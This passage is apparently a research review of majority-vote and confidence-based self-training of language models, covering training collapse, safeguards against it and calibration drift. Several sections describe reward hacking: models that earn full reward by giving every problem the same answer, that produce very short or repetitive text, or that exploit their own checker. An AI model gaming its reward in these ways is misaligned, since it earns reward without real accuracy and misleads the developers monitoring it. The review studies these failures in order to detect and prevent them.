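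Full steps aren't necessary for convergence, only for the quoted rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. With $\beta = 1$, a full round late in training cuts the remaining gap to 37% of its size. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the gap shrinks by about 6% per round and takes roughly 11 rounds to halve. (One inequality in the proof is slightly too strong except in the limit. The argument survives, because the gap shrinks most slowly at the start, and one can use that slowest rate as the bound.)

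The assumption that the same answer always wins is harder to accept. He et al. checked it on four problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, using 1,024 responses per vote. The winner never changed in 50 steps, and the leading answers' share of responses rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%. But their normal training used only eight responses per vote. With eight responses and answer probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the second most likely answer gets more votes than the most likely one about 36% of the time, so the winner could easily change by chance.

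### Rising reward, falling accuracy

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with rewards based on the correct answers. They tested both versions on competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. Early in training, the majority-vote version did as well as the other and sometimes better. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on the tests fell.

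They also tracked reward accuracy, the share of responses that got the same reward they would have got if scored against the correct answer. This can stay above zero even when the vote is wrong. Suppose three of eight responses give the winning answer, which is wrong, two give the right answer, and three give assorted other wrong answers. The first five responses get the wrong reward, but the last three correctly get nothing, so reward accuracy is 3/8. If training then makes all eight responses give the wrong winning answer, all eight are wrongly rewarded and reward accuracy drops to zero.

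Sampling more responses per vote made this problem worse. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per vote and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A larger sample identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so training pushes the model towards that answer more strongly.

Reusing old votes was even worse. When the researchers split each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates, most updates relied on votes from an earlier version of the model, and training collapsed within 20 steps. When they combined the most stable settings they had found, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

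One of the models He and colleagues tested never collapsed, so their evidence doesn't support their claim that collapse is inevitable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on reasoning examples, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 for the whole run, while that of the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200. Collapse is fair to expect from a base model on a large training set, but other cases remain open.

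Shafayat and colleagues reported the same rise and fall in 2025. In an extreme form of reward hacking, the model earns full reward by giving every problem the same answer.

### Rewards for confidence

Some methods skip the vote and reward confidence directly. He and colleagues tuned and compared five rewards on the same model and data.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
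| Majority vote | Matching the most frequent answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens chosen | Repetitive text |

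The failures follow from the formulas. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a total probability of 0.37. A response of ten tokens at 0.95 has a total of 0.60, so the probability reward scores it higher, even though each token was less probable. Averaging across tokens removes the bias toward short responses but rewards repetition. Once a model has begun to repeat a phrase, the next token is nearly certain, and a long run of such tokens raises the average for the whole response.

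Majority voting avoids both loopholes because it uses only the final answer, which probably explains why accuracy declines more slowly with it. However, a model can still exploit majority voting by giving the same answer to every question.

### One problem at a time

A rise in test accuracy could mean that training corrects mistakes, or that it makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. To find out which, He and colleagues randomly chose 25 problems and trained the model on each one separately for 100 passes, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They then checked whether the model's most likely response was right.

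The model's most likely answer changed on only three of the 25 problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer. In the two successes, the response with the highest reward had usually been right from the start. The model was already more confident in the correct answer, and training made that answer its most likely response.

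Training on the wrong answer to one problem can still help the model solve another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. Each time, the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. These were the same two problems whose answers had become correct when the model trained on them directly. The model was already close to answering them correctly, so a general increase in decisiveness may have been enough to change its answers.

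He et al. found the same thing on a slightly larger scale, using 32 problems selected because the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the training labels was right, yet accuracy on two competition sets had improved and the model had not collapsed.

### Why large training sets collapse and small ones don't

In 600-step runs, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. The results for 32 and 512 problems held for all three random seeds. Training directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable and raised accuracy on both that test and AIME 2024.

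The sharpening theorem can't explain this because it treats each problem separately. He et al. suggest that a small set lets the model memorise answers through local changes, and they found that training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32. Ding gives a more exact explanation, in which collapse happens because training on one problem affects the others through shared parameters.

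In Ding's model every problem $i$ has two possible answers, A and B, and the log-odds of A are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is common to all of them, and $\lambda$ says how strongly $v$ affects each answer. The shared part could be a preference for a particular number or for short answers. If $p$ is the probability of A and each vote uses three responses, the average push on a problem is proportional to

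$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when A leads and negative when B leads. Its size grows until the leading answer reaches about 79%, and then shrinks.

If half the problems in a training set lean towards A and half lean equally strongly towards B, their pushes on $v$ cancel. Chance may then move $v$ slightly towards A. If the problems are below 79%, this shift strengthens the push from those leaning towards A and weakens the push from those leaning towards B, so $v$ moves further towards A. Above 79%, the shift has the opposite effect on both pushes, and the bias dies away.

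Whether the bias wins is a matter of time. With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameter receives only $1/N$ of the training, so a larger set keeps the problems undecided for longer. The shared parameter collects a push from all of them, and its growth rate doesn't depend on $N$. Ding derives a critical number of problems:

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

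where $\delta$ is the size of the chance imbalance, $a$ is the model's initial confidence and $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$. In simulations, collapse began when $\lambda^2 N \ln[F^*/F(a)]$ reached about 2.6.

If $\lambda = 0.1$, the critical number is about 500 problems for a model that starts with 62% on its preferred answers, and about 10,000 for one that starts with 75%. This value of $\lambda$ was chosen for easy arithmetic, so the resemblance to the threshold that He and colleagues found is a coincidence. The useful prediction is that less certain models should collapse on smaller training sets. He and colleagues found that base models, which start out less certain, do collapse sooner.

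Ding also tested the idea in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and putting it back caused collapse. This is good causal evidence, but the network was much smaller than the ones people deploy. The quantitative predictions could rank runs by risk, but they underestimated how often collapse would happen and matched the outcomes no better than a rule that always predicts collapse.

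In Ding's theory, larger votes don't lower the critical number of problems, but in He and colleagues' experiment, they made collapse happen sooner. Both may be right, because the theory is about whether collapse happens and the experiment was about how soon.

### Early votes and lasting answers

Shared bias explains how many problems can end up with the same answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, ask a narrower question, which is what decides the answer that a single problem settles on. They treat it as a race between the two leading answers. The votes are noisy, so the runner-up may win the first few, and each win makes the next one more likely. Their approximate formula for the runner-up's chance of winning the race is

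$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0 + B}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\zeta_0$ is the leader's initial advantage in log-odds, $\eta$ is the effective step size, $\sigma$ measures the noise of the votes and $\Phi^c(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The remaining term, $B$, comes from the network. Lowering the probability of a third answer also changes the parameters behind the two leaders, and one leader may suffer more than the other.

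If $B$ is zero and the leader's advantage equals one standard deviation of the noise, the runner-up wins 16% of the time. Cutting the step size to a quarter halves the noise and reduces this to about 2%. So smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, but only if $B$ is small. When $B$ is negative and larger in magnitude than the leader's advantage, the runner-up is more likely to win, and smaller steps increase its chances further.

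The experiments testing this used ten-option multiple-choice questions and three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. A simulation predicted each run before training, from measurements of the starting model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, under training settings on which the simulation hadn't been checked, its predictions had a Brier score of 0.149 (lower is better). The simulation needed no fitting, yet it did better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes, which scored about 0.224. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached 95% on one answer, and no other answer ever overtook it.

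These results weaken the assumption that the initial majority always wins. When 64 questions trained together, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing. A change of leader can improve accuracy, since the leader was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But nothing in the training favours correct answers. The study covers only single-letter answers, so the formula may not apply to long chains of reasoning, where many different responses lead to the same answer.

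Hwang and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who observed an early period in training when the right answer is still present, but only in the minority. After that period, a wrong majority is nearly irreversible. Any correction therefore has to come early, but the accuracy curve still looks healthy at that stage.

### How wrong votes can still improve a model

Majority-vote training works as well as training on correct answers, even though votes lock in mistakes. Wilson and colleagues (2026), whose analysis Hwang and colleagues summarise, explain this by the way each update combines the effects of a whole batch of problems. Wrong votes on different problems push the model in inconsistent directions and largely cancel, while right votes push in partly shared directions and add up. The total can then resemble the update from correct answers even if many individual votes are wrong.

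A toy calculation shows when wrong votes cancel out. Suppose half the votes on a batch of 64 problems are right, and each vote pushes with strength 1. The 32 right votes all push the same way, for a total of 32. If the 32 wrong votes push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their total is only about √32, or 5.7. But if they all favour the same answer, they don't cancel, and their total is also 32.

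This suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Early in training, the model's mistakes vary and partly cancel out, so training on the whole batch is useful even while the model settles on wrong answers to individual problems. Then a shared bias of the kind Ding describes grows, the mistakes become more alike and cancel less, and accuracy falls. The reward rises throughout because it measures agreement. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, but it is consistent with all of them.

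Adding up right votes doesn't explain the gains from the 32 problems whose labels were all wrong, because those problems had no right votes. Some of those gains may have nothing to do with the answers. He and colleagues cite earlier work that traces early gains to models learning the expected output format, which they can learn from wrong labels as well as from right ones.

Models also differ in how many wrong labels they can be trained on before their performance falls. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, deliberately corrupted the labels in ordinary reinforcement learning. For Llama models on mathematics, test performance fell once half or more of the labels were wrong, but the training reward stayed about the same at every level of corruption. The models had memorised the wrong answers, so a developer who watched only the reward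 would have missed the decline.

### Using collapse to compare models

Since weaker starting models collapse sooner, He and colleagues propose using collapse to compare them. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, the model's answers to a given question almost all agree, and they are nearly always wrong. A developer with several candidate models would run a short, deliberately aggressive version of majority-vote training on each and pick the one that takes the most steps to collapse.

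Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed between steps 14 and 195. Those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, and finding the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The sample is small, and much of the pattern could come from differences between the families.

He and colleagues also say the test has the advantage of not needing correct answers. But they define it using reward accuracy, which can't be computed without knowing which answers are right. A developer without labels would need a substitute, such as the point at which the model starts giving the same answer to different problems, and would have to check that the substitute ranks models in the same way as the original test.

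Rahman and colleagues found a similar signal in training with correct answers. They trained on only eight problems and noted when the reward came within 1% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached that point in 302 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached it in 55 steps and gained 10.8. A reward that nears its maximum quickly suggests memorisation, so training on a small set can be stable without teaching the model much. They could predict which models would generalise from whether the reasoning steps supported the final answer, but not from the variety of the responses.

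### Safeguards and their limits

One common remedy is to reward the model for unusual answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large such a bonus has to be. Their bonus is a coefficient times the negative logarithm of the share of the group's responses that gave the same answer. Suppose seven of eight responses agree. The majority reward gives each of the seven 1 more than the eighth, while the bonus gives the eighth ln 7, or 1.95, times the coefficient more than each of the seven. The eighth therefore receives the higher total reward if the coefficient exceeds 1/1.95, or 0.51.

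The bonus's effect also depends on where the algorithm adds it. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation. If one answer in eight disagrees with the rest, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division raises the majority's advantage from 1 to 3. A bonus added after the division then needs a coefficient of about 1.55 to outweigh that advantage. A developer who copies a coefficient from someone else's code without checking the order of these operations may get no protection.

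Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems they counted had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. Applying the bonus before the division, with a coefficient of 0.6, cut this share to at most 2%, while applying it after the division with the same coefficient left the share between 62% and 77%.

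| Model | Accuracy of one response | At least one of 32 responses right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| Trained with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% |

The untrained model's single responses were right 35.4% of the time, so on this measure the bonus removed nearly all the benefit of training. That benefit was limited, because a model that always gave its initial majority answer would score only 50% on these problems. Training without the bonus came close to 50% by making the model commit to its majority answer. When a separate model picked the best of 32 responses, the untrained model scored 60.3%, compared with 56.9% after training with the bonus and 52.6% after training without it. Anyone who plans to use such a selector might do better with the untrained model.

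Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a single problem in isolation, that a bonus which treats all answers alike never changes their order. The bonus can keep the right answer from disappearing, but it can't move it ahead of a wrong majority answer. In their analysis, raising the sampling temperature changes only the speed of collapse.

Ding tried to counter the shared bias with a bonus that rewards varied answers across a batch of problems. The bonus stopped the model from favouring one answer everywhere, but in the Transformer the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still fell.

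Co-Reward adds a vote on a rephrased version of the question and gives a response one point for each vote it matches. This should help when the model makes a mistake because it misreads a particular wording. But a wrong answer still earns both points if the model gives it for both wordings, which also happens when the model gives the same answer to every question.

Some methods take their votes from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the model's past weights. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, the teacher lags the model by about 100 steps, so its votes respond more slowly to a temporary drift in the model. But if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, the teacher eventually gives it too. To prevent this, the lag has to be long compared with the planned training run.

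Fixed targets remove the feedback completely, and Shafayat et al. found training on them stable, but it can still fail under some conditions. He et al. collected eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates from those stored responses and votes. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on all three competition tests fell to zero. The results probably differ because He et al. froze the responses as well as the labels and made each update on a single problem. A developer who stores labels should still sample new responses and keep the batches large.

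A stronger remedy is to reward something other than agreement. He et al. trained small Qwen models to write arithmetic expressions equal to a target number, and had the model check each of its own solutions. Checking such an expression is much easier than finding one, but many factual questions have no similarly easy check. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, which the researchers attribute to the model exploiting its own checker, and then recovered to above 0.5 while the true success rate kept rising. The method worked for the base model with only one of two checking prompts, but it worked with both for an instruction-tuned version, which improved from above 60% to over 80%.

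Preparing the model beforehand can help too. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on worked reasoning and gave it extra pre-training on mathematics. It then generalised with few examples, with noisy labels and with rewards it generated itself, after failing to do so in all three cases before. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone didn't achieve this.

Developers can stop training early, but they need a held-out set of problems with correct answers to know when. Without one, they can at least track how often the most common final answer appears across different problems. A sudden rise is a sign of the constant-answer collapse. This check will not detect a model that has settled on a different wrong answer for each problem.

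## Measuring confidence from round to round

Counting how often the same answer recurs across problems can detect a collapse, but a model's confidence can become unreliable well before then, while its accuracy holds steady. Sumit and colleagues measured this loss of reliability over their five rounds of self-training on Qwen3-1.7B.

The researchers' standard loop is self-training without an agreement filter. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions once, then trained on its answers for two passes. The loop therefore isolates one part of consistency training, learning from one's own outputs. Methods that also select for agreement should sharpen confidence more, because a majority-vote reward moves probability towards the leading answer on average. The researchers tested the model from every round on the same 600 multiple-choice questions and ran the main comparisons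 with three random seeds.

### Starting from a calibrated model

Judging the effect of each round by whether ECE rose would have been misleading here, because the untrained model was already 96% confident on average. Its confidence had almost no room to rise, so five rounds of self-training increased ECE by only 0.015. Anything that lowered its confidence also improved ECE, whether or not the drop was justified.

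Sumit and colleagues therefore measured change from a calibrated start. They took the temperature that they had fitted to the untrained model on half of the test questions, $T_0$, and applied it unchanged to the model from the fifth round. On the other half of the questions, they computed

$$\text{drift} = \text{average confidence at } T_0 - \text{accuracy}$$

and then swapped the halves and averaged the two results. Positive drift means that training has made the model overconfident, and negative drift means that it has made the model underconfident. If drift is near zero, the temperature fitted before training still gives about the right overall level of confidence.

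Drift doesn't measure discrimination, so the researchers also tracked AUROC, which can mislead when a model is very confident. Before training, 283 of the 600 chosen answers had a confidence of at least 0.999999. Saving those probabilities with ordinary rounding makes many of them tie, and training that only makes the probabilities less extreme will then break the ties and appear to improve the ranking. The researchers avoided this by keeping the log-probabilities at full precision. They also subtracted each option letter's average score, because models often give particular letters higher scores whatever the question.

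### What five rounds changed

| Measure | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, and the change in AUROC was within the noise for every seed. Drift was +0.049, so the model ended with an average confidence of about 62% and an accuracy of about 57%. Most of the change was in the model's confidence temperature.

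The ranking got worse at the top. Among the 120 questions in the most confident fifth, the number the model answered correctly fell from about 104 to about 96, so its error rate rose from 13% to 20%. Average precision, which gives extra weight to the answers at the top of the ranking, fell clearly in all three seeds. AUROC did not show the decline because it weights every pair of right and wrong answers equally, so a loss at the top can have little effect on it when many pairs further down are unchanged. For a developer who plans to accept the most confident answers without checking them, the error rate in the top fifth matters more than AUROC.

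### Why exact samples should cause no drift

Self-training didn't have to raise the model's confidence, since the expected update from exact samples is zero. An example with two possible answers shows how the individual updates cancel. Let $p$ be the probability of answer A and $z$ its log-odds. A training step of size $\eta$ raises $z$ by $\eta(1-p)$ if the sampled answer is A and lowers it by $\eta p$ if the answer is B. On average, the change is

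$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = p\cdot\eta(1-p) - (1-p)\cdot\eta p = 0$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.9. The model samples A 90% of the time, and each A raises $z$ by 0.1 steps. It samples B the other 10% of the time, and each B lowers $z$ by 0.9 steps. B moves $z$ nine times as far but is sampled one-ninth as often, so the two effects cancel on average.

The standard loop upset this balance in two ways.

Like many developers, Sumit and colleagues truncated the samples with top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, here 0.95, and discards the rest. If A has probability 0.96, the model always samples A. Each sample raises $z$ a little, and because B is never sampled, nothing lowers it again. The effect compounds, because a sharper model has more tokens above the threshold. The share of tokens chosen this way, with effectively no randomness, rose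 from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds.

The loop also trained on each answer twice. The first pass changes the model, so by the second pass the stored answer is a fixed target rather than a sample from the model's current distribution. The loss on a fixed target is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 1. If a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40% on each of many similar questions, it will store A for about 60% of the questions and B for the rest. Enough passes would make it certain of the stored answer to every question, even though the overall split between A and B hadn't changed.

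(Even a single pass only approximates the ideal. The model writes all 3,000 answers at the start of a round and trains on 16 at a time, so the last answers are nearly 190 updates old when it reaches them.)

### Separating the two causes

To test this explanation, the researchers removed truncation and repetition separately and then together. They tracked entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token predictions are, on the answers it generated. In the standard loop, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117. The table gives the average share of entropy retained from one round to the next.

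| Training in each round | Sampling | Entropy kept per round | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes over all answers | Truncated | 0.795 | 3 |
| Two passes over all answers | Exact | 0.856 | 1 |
| Two passes over a random half | Truncated | 0.881 | 3 |
| One pass over all answers | Truncated | 0.944 | 3 |
| One pass over all answers | Exact | 1.003 | 1 |

Entropy stayed flat with one pass and exact sampling, as the algebra predicts. This result comes from a single seed, but the agreement would be surprising if the theory were wrong.

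Sumit and colleagues conclude that repetition causes most of the sharpening and truncation causes the rest. This seems right, but some of the benefit of a single pass may come from training for fewer steps. The random-half control makes two passes over half of the answers, which takes as many steps as one pass over all of them, and it achieved more than half of the improvement that came from switching to one pass. The control also repeats fewer answers than the standard loop, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the benefit comes from training less.

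Truncation can be a deliberate choice. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) trains a model on its own unchecked code, sampled at a shifted temperature and with truncation. This suppressed the long tail of unlikely tokens, but where several continuations were plausible, it preserved or even increased the model's uncertainty between them. A developer who wants better code may accept the change to the distribution, but should expect to recalibrate the model.

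Stable entropy during generation doesn't guarantee stable calibration on a test. In the run with one pass and exact sampling, entropy barely changed, but the drift on the multiple-choice questions was −0.073, so the model had become underconfident. The model wrote short trivia answers in training but chose between option letters in the test, and the zero-gradient argument predicts no average movement only for the training task. Entropy is easy to collect and useful as a warning sign, but it can't replace a set of questions with known answers.

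### Keeping only the confident answers

In one experiment that came closer to consistency training, the researchers trained the model in each round on the more confident half of its answers. The model would probably repeat a high-probability answer, so filtering by confidence should keep many of the same answers as filtering by agreement.

After five rounds, the drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for the control, which trained on a random half of the data for the same number of steps. The model also sharpened faster with the filter, keeping 0.830 of its entropy per round compared with 0.881. The filtered loop used half the standard loop's training data but produced nearly as much overconfidence.

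We would expect this from the two-answer example. There, the occasional B answers push the model strongly away from A, which cancels the pushes towards A. A filter that discards low-confidence answers removes those B answers, so nothing offsets the pushes towards A.

However, the filtered run used only one seed and one rule for choosing answers. The control's drift had a standard deviation of 0.021 across its three seeds, so the gap could easily be smaller in a replication. Sumit and colleagues call the gap a warning, not a result. They also cite a proof by Fu and colleagues (2025) that confidence filtering can prevent collapse when the original model scores several candidate answers to each question. The two findings are compatible because a model can avoid collapse and still become overconfident.

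Filtering responses for correctness has different effects. One baseline in *EpiCaR*, STaR, trains a model only on responses that reach the known right answer. After three rounds on mathematics problems, the AUROC of Qwen-3-4B rose from 0.676 to 0.765, meaning that its confidence ranked answers better, but its ECE also rose, from 0.093 to 0.273. Fitting a new temperature reduced the ECE only to 0.154, so temperature didn't explain all of the increase. For the larger Qwen-3-8B, both measures fell slightly. The confidence scores came from asking the model whether its answer was correct, so they aren't directly comparable with scores read from option letters. But they do show that the stable ranking in the plain loop may not carry over to loops that select what the model trains on.

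### What the remedies change

Researchers have proposed many ways to stop self-training from narrowing a model's distribution. Sumit and colleagues tested several in the same training loop and measured how each affected confidence. None of the methods in the table changed accuracy by more than about a point.

| Training | Drift | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
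| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| One pass per round | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

The entropy bonus, the single pass and truncated cross-entropy all kept the calibrated model close to calibrated, but none improved AUROC by more than chance could explain.

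The entropy bonus simply rewards the model for keeping its predictions spread out. Truncated cross-entropy, which *ForTIFAI* (2025) introduced, changes the loss on each token of the training answer. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token, the loss is

$$\text{TCE}(p) = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } p \le \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } p > \gamma \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the model learns nothing from a token that it already predicts with probability 0.96. Top-p sampling leaves only one option for such a token, so training on the samples would otherwise keep raising its probability, with no sampled alternatives to lower it. This probably explains why the loss prevents most of the drift without changing the sampler.

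Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^{\gamma}$, which gradually reduces the weight of confident tokens. It produced a better ranking but left the model clearly underconfident, because focal loss isn't a strictly proper scoring rule. With $\gamma = 2$, a forecaster who believes a claim is 90% likely minimises expected focal loss by reporting about 69%, so better optimisation would only move the model closer to that underconfident value.

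Training on two samples per question also improved the ranking. If a model splits 60/40 between two answers, its two samples disagree 48% of the time, compared with 18% for a 90/10 split. Disagreeing targets keep the model from committing to one answer, and they occur mostly where the model is unsure, which may be why its confidence becomes more informative. A majority vote would remove the disagreement that seems to have helped here.

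Mixing in reference answers, the standard defence against collapse, had the largest drift in the table (−0.190). Yet its raw ECE improved by 0.072, which made it look like a clear success. This result best illustrates why the starting model has to be calibrated first.

The differences in AUROC are small, between 0.01 and 0.04, and they come from one small model with three seeds per method. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. They also couldn't separate the benefit of focal loss from that of training less, because the random-half control reached an AUROC of 0.721, and the gap between it and focal loss was within the noise. I wouldn't choose between focal loss and two samples on this evidence, but it is fairly clear that whatever improved the ranking also shifted the temperature.

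### Recalibrating without labels

A shift in temperature is easy to correct if the developer has fresh labelled questions after every round. Sumit and colleagues tried to do it without them. Their method, entropy matching, chooses the temperature $T_g$ for round $g$ so that the model's predictions are as spread out, on average, as those of the calibrated starting model:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} H\big(\text{softmax}(z_g(x)/T_g)\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} H\big(\text{softmax}(z_0(x)/T_0)\big)$$

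Here $z_g(x)$ is the set of logits for question $x$ in round $g$, and $H$ is the entropy of the resulting probabilities. Suppose the calibrated model's log-odds on a typical two-option question are 2, a confidence of 88%. If training raises the log-odds to 3, or 95%, dividing by a temperature of 1.5 brings them back to 2.

| Model and training | ECE with original temperature | ECE with entropy matching | ECE with temperature refitted on labels |
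|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, standard loop | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, two exact samples | 0.112 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| 1.7B, focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8B, reference answers only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Entropy matching did almost as well as using labels, except with label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened targets. There it reached 0.102, compared with 0.081 for the refitted temperature. Label smoothing probably changes the shape of the distribution in a way that adjusting a single temperature can't undo.

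In the standard loop, even the labelled temperature hardly improved ECE, although the drift was clear. With a few hundred questions, accuracy within each bin varies by chance, which keeps ECE from getting very close to zero and can hide a drift of 0.05.

Focal loss followed by entropy matching gave the best combination of ranking and calibration. Its AUROC after recalibration was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop.

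Entropy matching needs labels once, to calibrate the starting model. It also depends on accuracy staying roughly constant, which it did here. Majority-vote training often raises accuracy at first and then makes it collapse. If accuracy rose from 57% to 70%, entropy matching would hold confidence near 57% and leave the model underconfident. If accuracy then collapsed to 10%, confidence would still be near 57%. So entropy matching is a reasonable correction between labelled checks, but it can't detect a collapse.

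Entropy matching is similar to, but simpler than, the method in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Models are often well calibrated after pre-training and overconfident after fine-tuning, so the method uses unlabelled questions to fit a temperature for the fine-tuned model that brings its probabilities close to those of the pre-trained model.

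Doing this on every question makes the fine-tuned model underconfident. Suppose there are two options, and the fine-tuned model gives 90% to an answer that the pre-trained model puts at 40%. No temperature can take that answer below 50%, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives both options 50%. With more than two options, a finite temperature can sometimes be best, although Luo and colleagues state the result more generally. The pre-trained model's 40% is also weak evidence of how often the fine-tuned model is right when it has learned something new.

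They therefore use only the questions on which the two models choose the same answer. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this reduced the average ECE across 57 subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.7% they got by fitting a temperature on a small labelled set. After many rounds of consistency training, the updated model may disagree with the original on a growing share of questions, which would make the remaining questions less representative.

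### When to recalibrate

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked whether calibration works best before, during or after repeated self-improvement. In most of their experiments, the model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer and revises it, without any training. In one arm, they first fine-tuned the model on a separate set of self-correction examples. The results are therefore weak evidence about repeated weight updates, though they bear on whether confidence becomes miscalibrated when a model builds on its own outputs.

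The experiments tested Llama-2-7B-chat and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Expected calibration error tended to rise over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first. This resembles the decline in the most confident fifth under self-training. Fine-tuning beforehand improved both accuracy and calibration for Llama-2 but worsened both for the distilled model, possibly because the examples suited the weaker model better.

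The paper is inconsistent about when to calibrate. Its abstract recommends calibrating in every round, but its results and conclusion favour calibrating once, after the last round. The results deserve more weight, and they show a much lower ECE for a single calibration at the end. Calibrating once at the start did badly, which fits the finding that a temperature set early becomes outdated.

The poor result for calibrating every round is harder to explain, because each round ended with a calibration and one would expect the last one to fix the problem. Huang and colleagues suggest that alternating between training and calibration dilutes the effect, but they didn't test this. The order matters less if a developer changes only the output temperature, because they can reset it at any time without affecting the weights. It matters more if they use the recalibrated confidence to choose which answers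 go into the next round.

### Whether calibration fails before accuracy

If calibration reliably failed first, a developer could use it as an early warning. *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) reports something close to this, but for models fine-tuned on a series of labelled tasks rather than on targets they generated themselves.

The main measure is the coverage of prediction sets. A prediction set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold using labelled examples so that the set is meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and coverage is how often it actually does.

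Sharpening can reduce coverage without changing accuracy. Suppose the threshold for including an answer in the set is 0.10, and a model gives 0.85 to a wrong answer and 0.15 to the right one. The set contains both, so the right answer is covered. If training moves the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the right answer drops out of the set. Accuracy stays the same because the model's top answer is still the wrong one.

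Across five models and seven sequences of classification tasks, the coverage loss averaged about 3.4 times the accuracy loss. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell by 31 points while its accuracy fell by 3. Methods designed to prevent forgetting didn't fix the coverage loss. In the hardest sequence, replaying 5% of the earlier training data cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7 but left a coverage loss of 22.8 points.

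Some of the most striking examples of coverage falling further than accuracy are weaker evidence than they look, because the model started no better than chance and had no accuracy to lose. After Pythia-1.4B trained on one unrelated task, its coverage on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while its accuracy moved by two points. But its accuracy had started at 0.30, and guessing among the three options would give 0.33. On two other tasks with two options each, its accuracy started at 0.39 and 0.49, while guessing would give 0.50.

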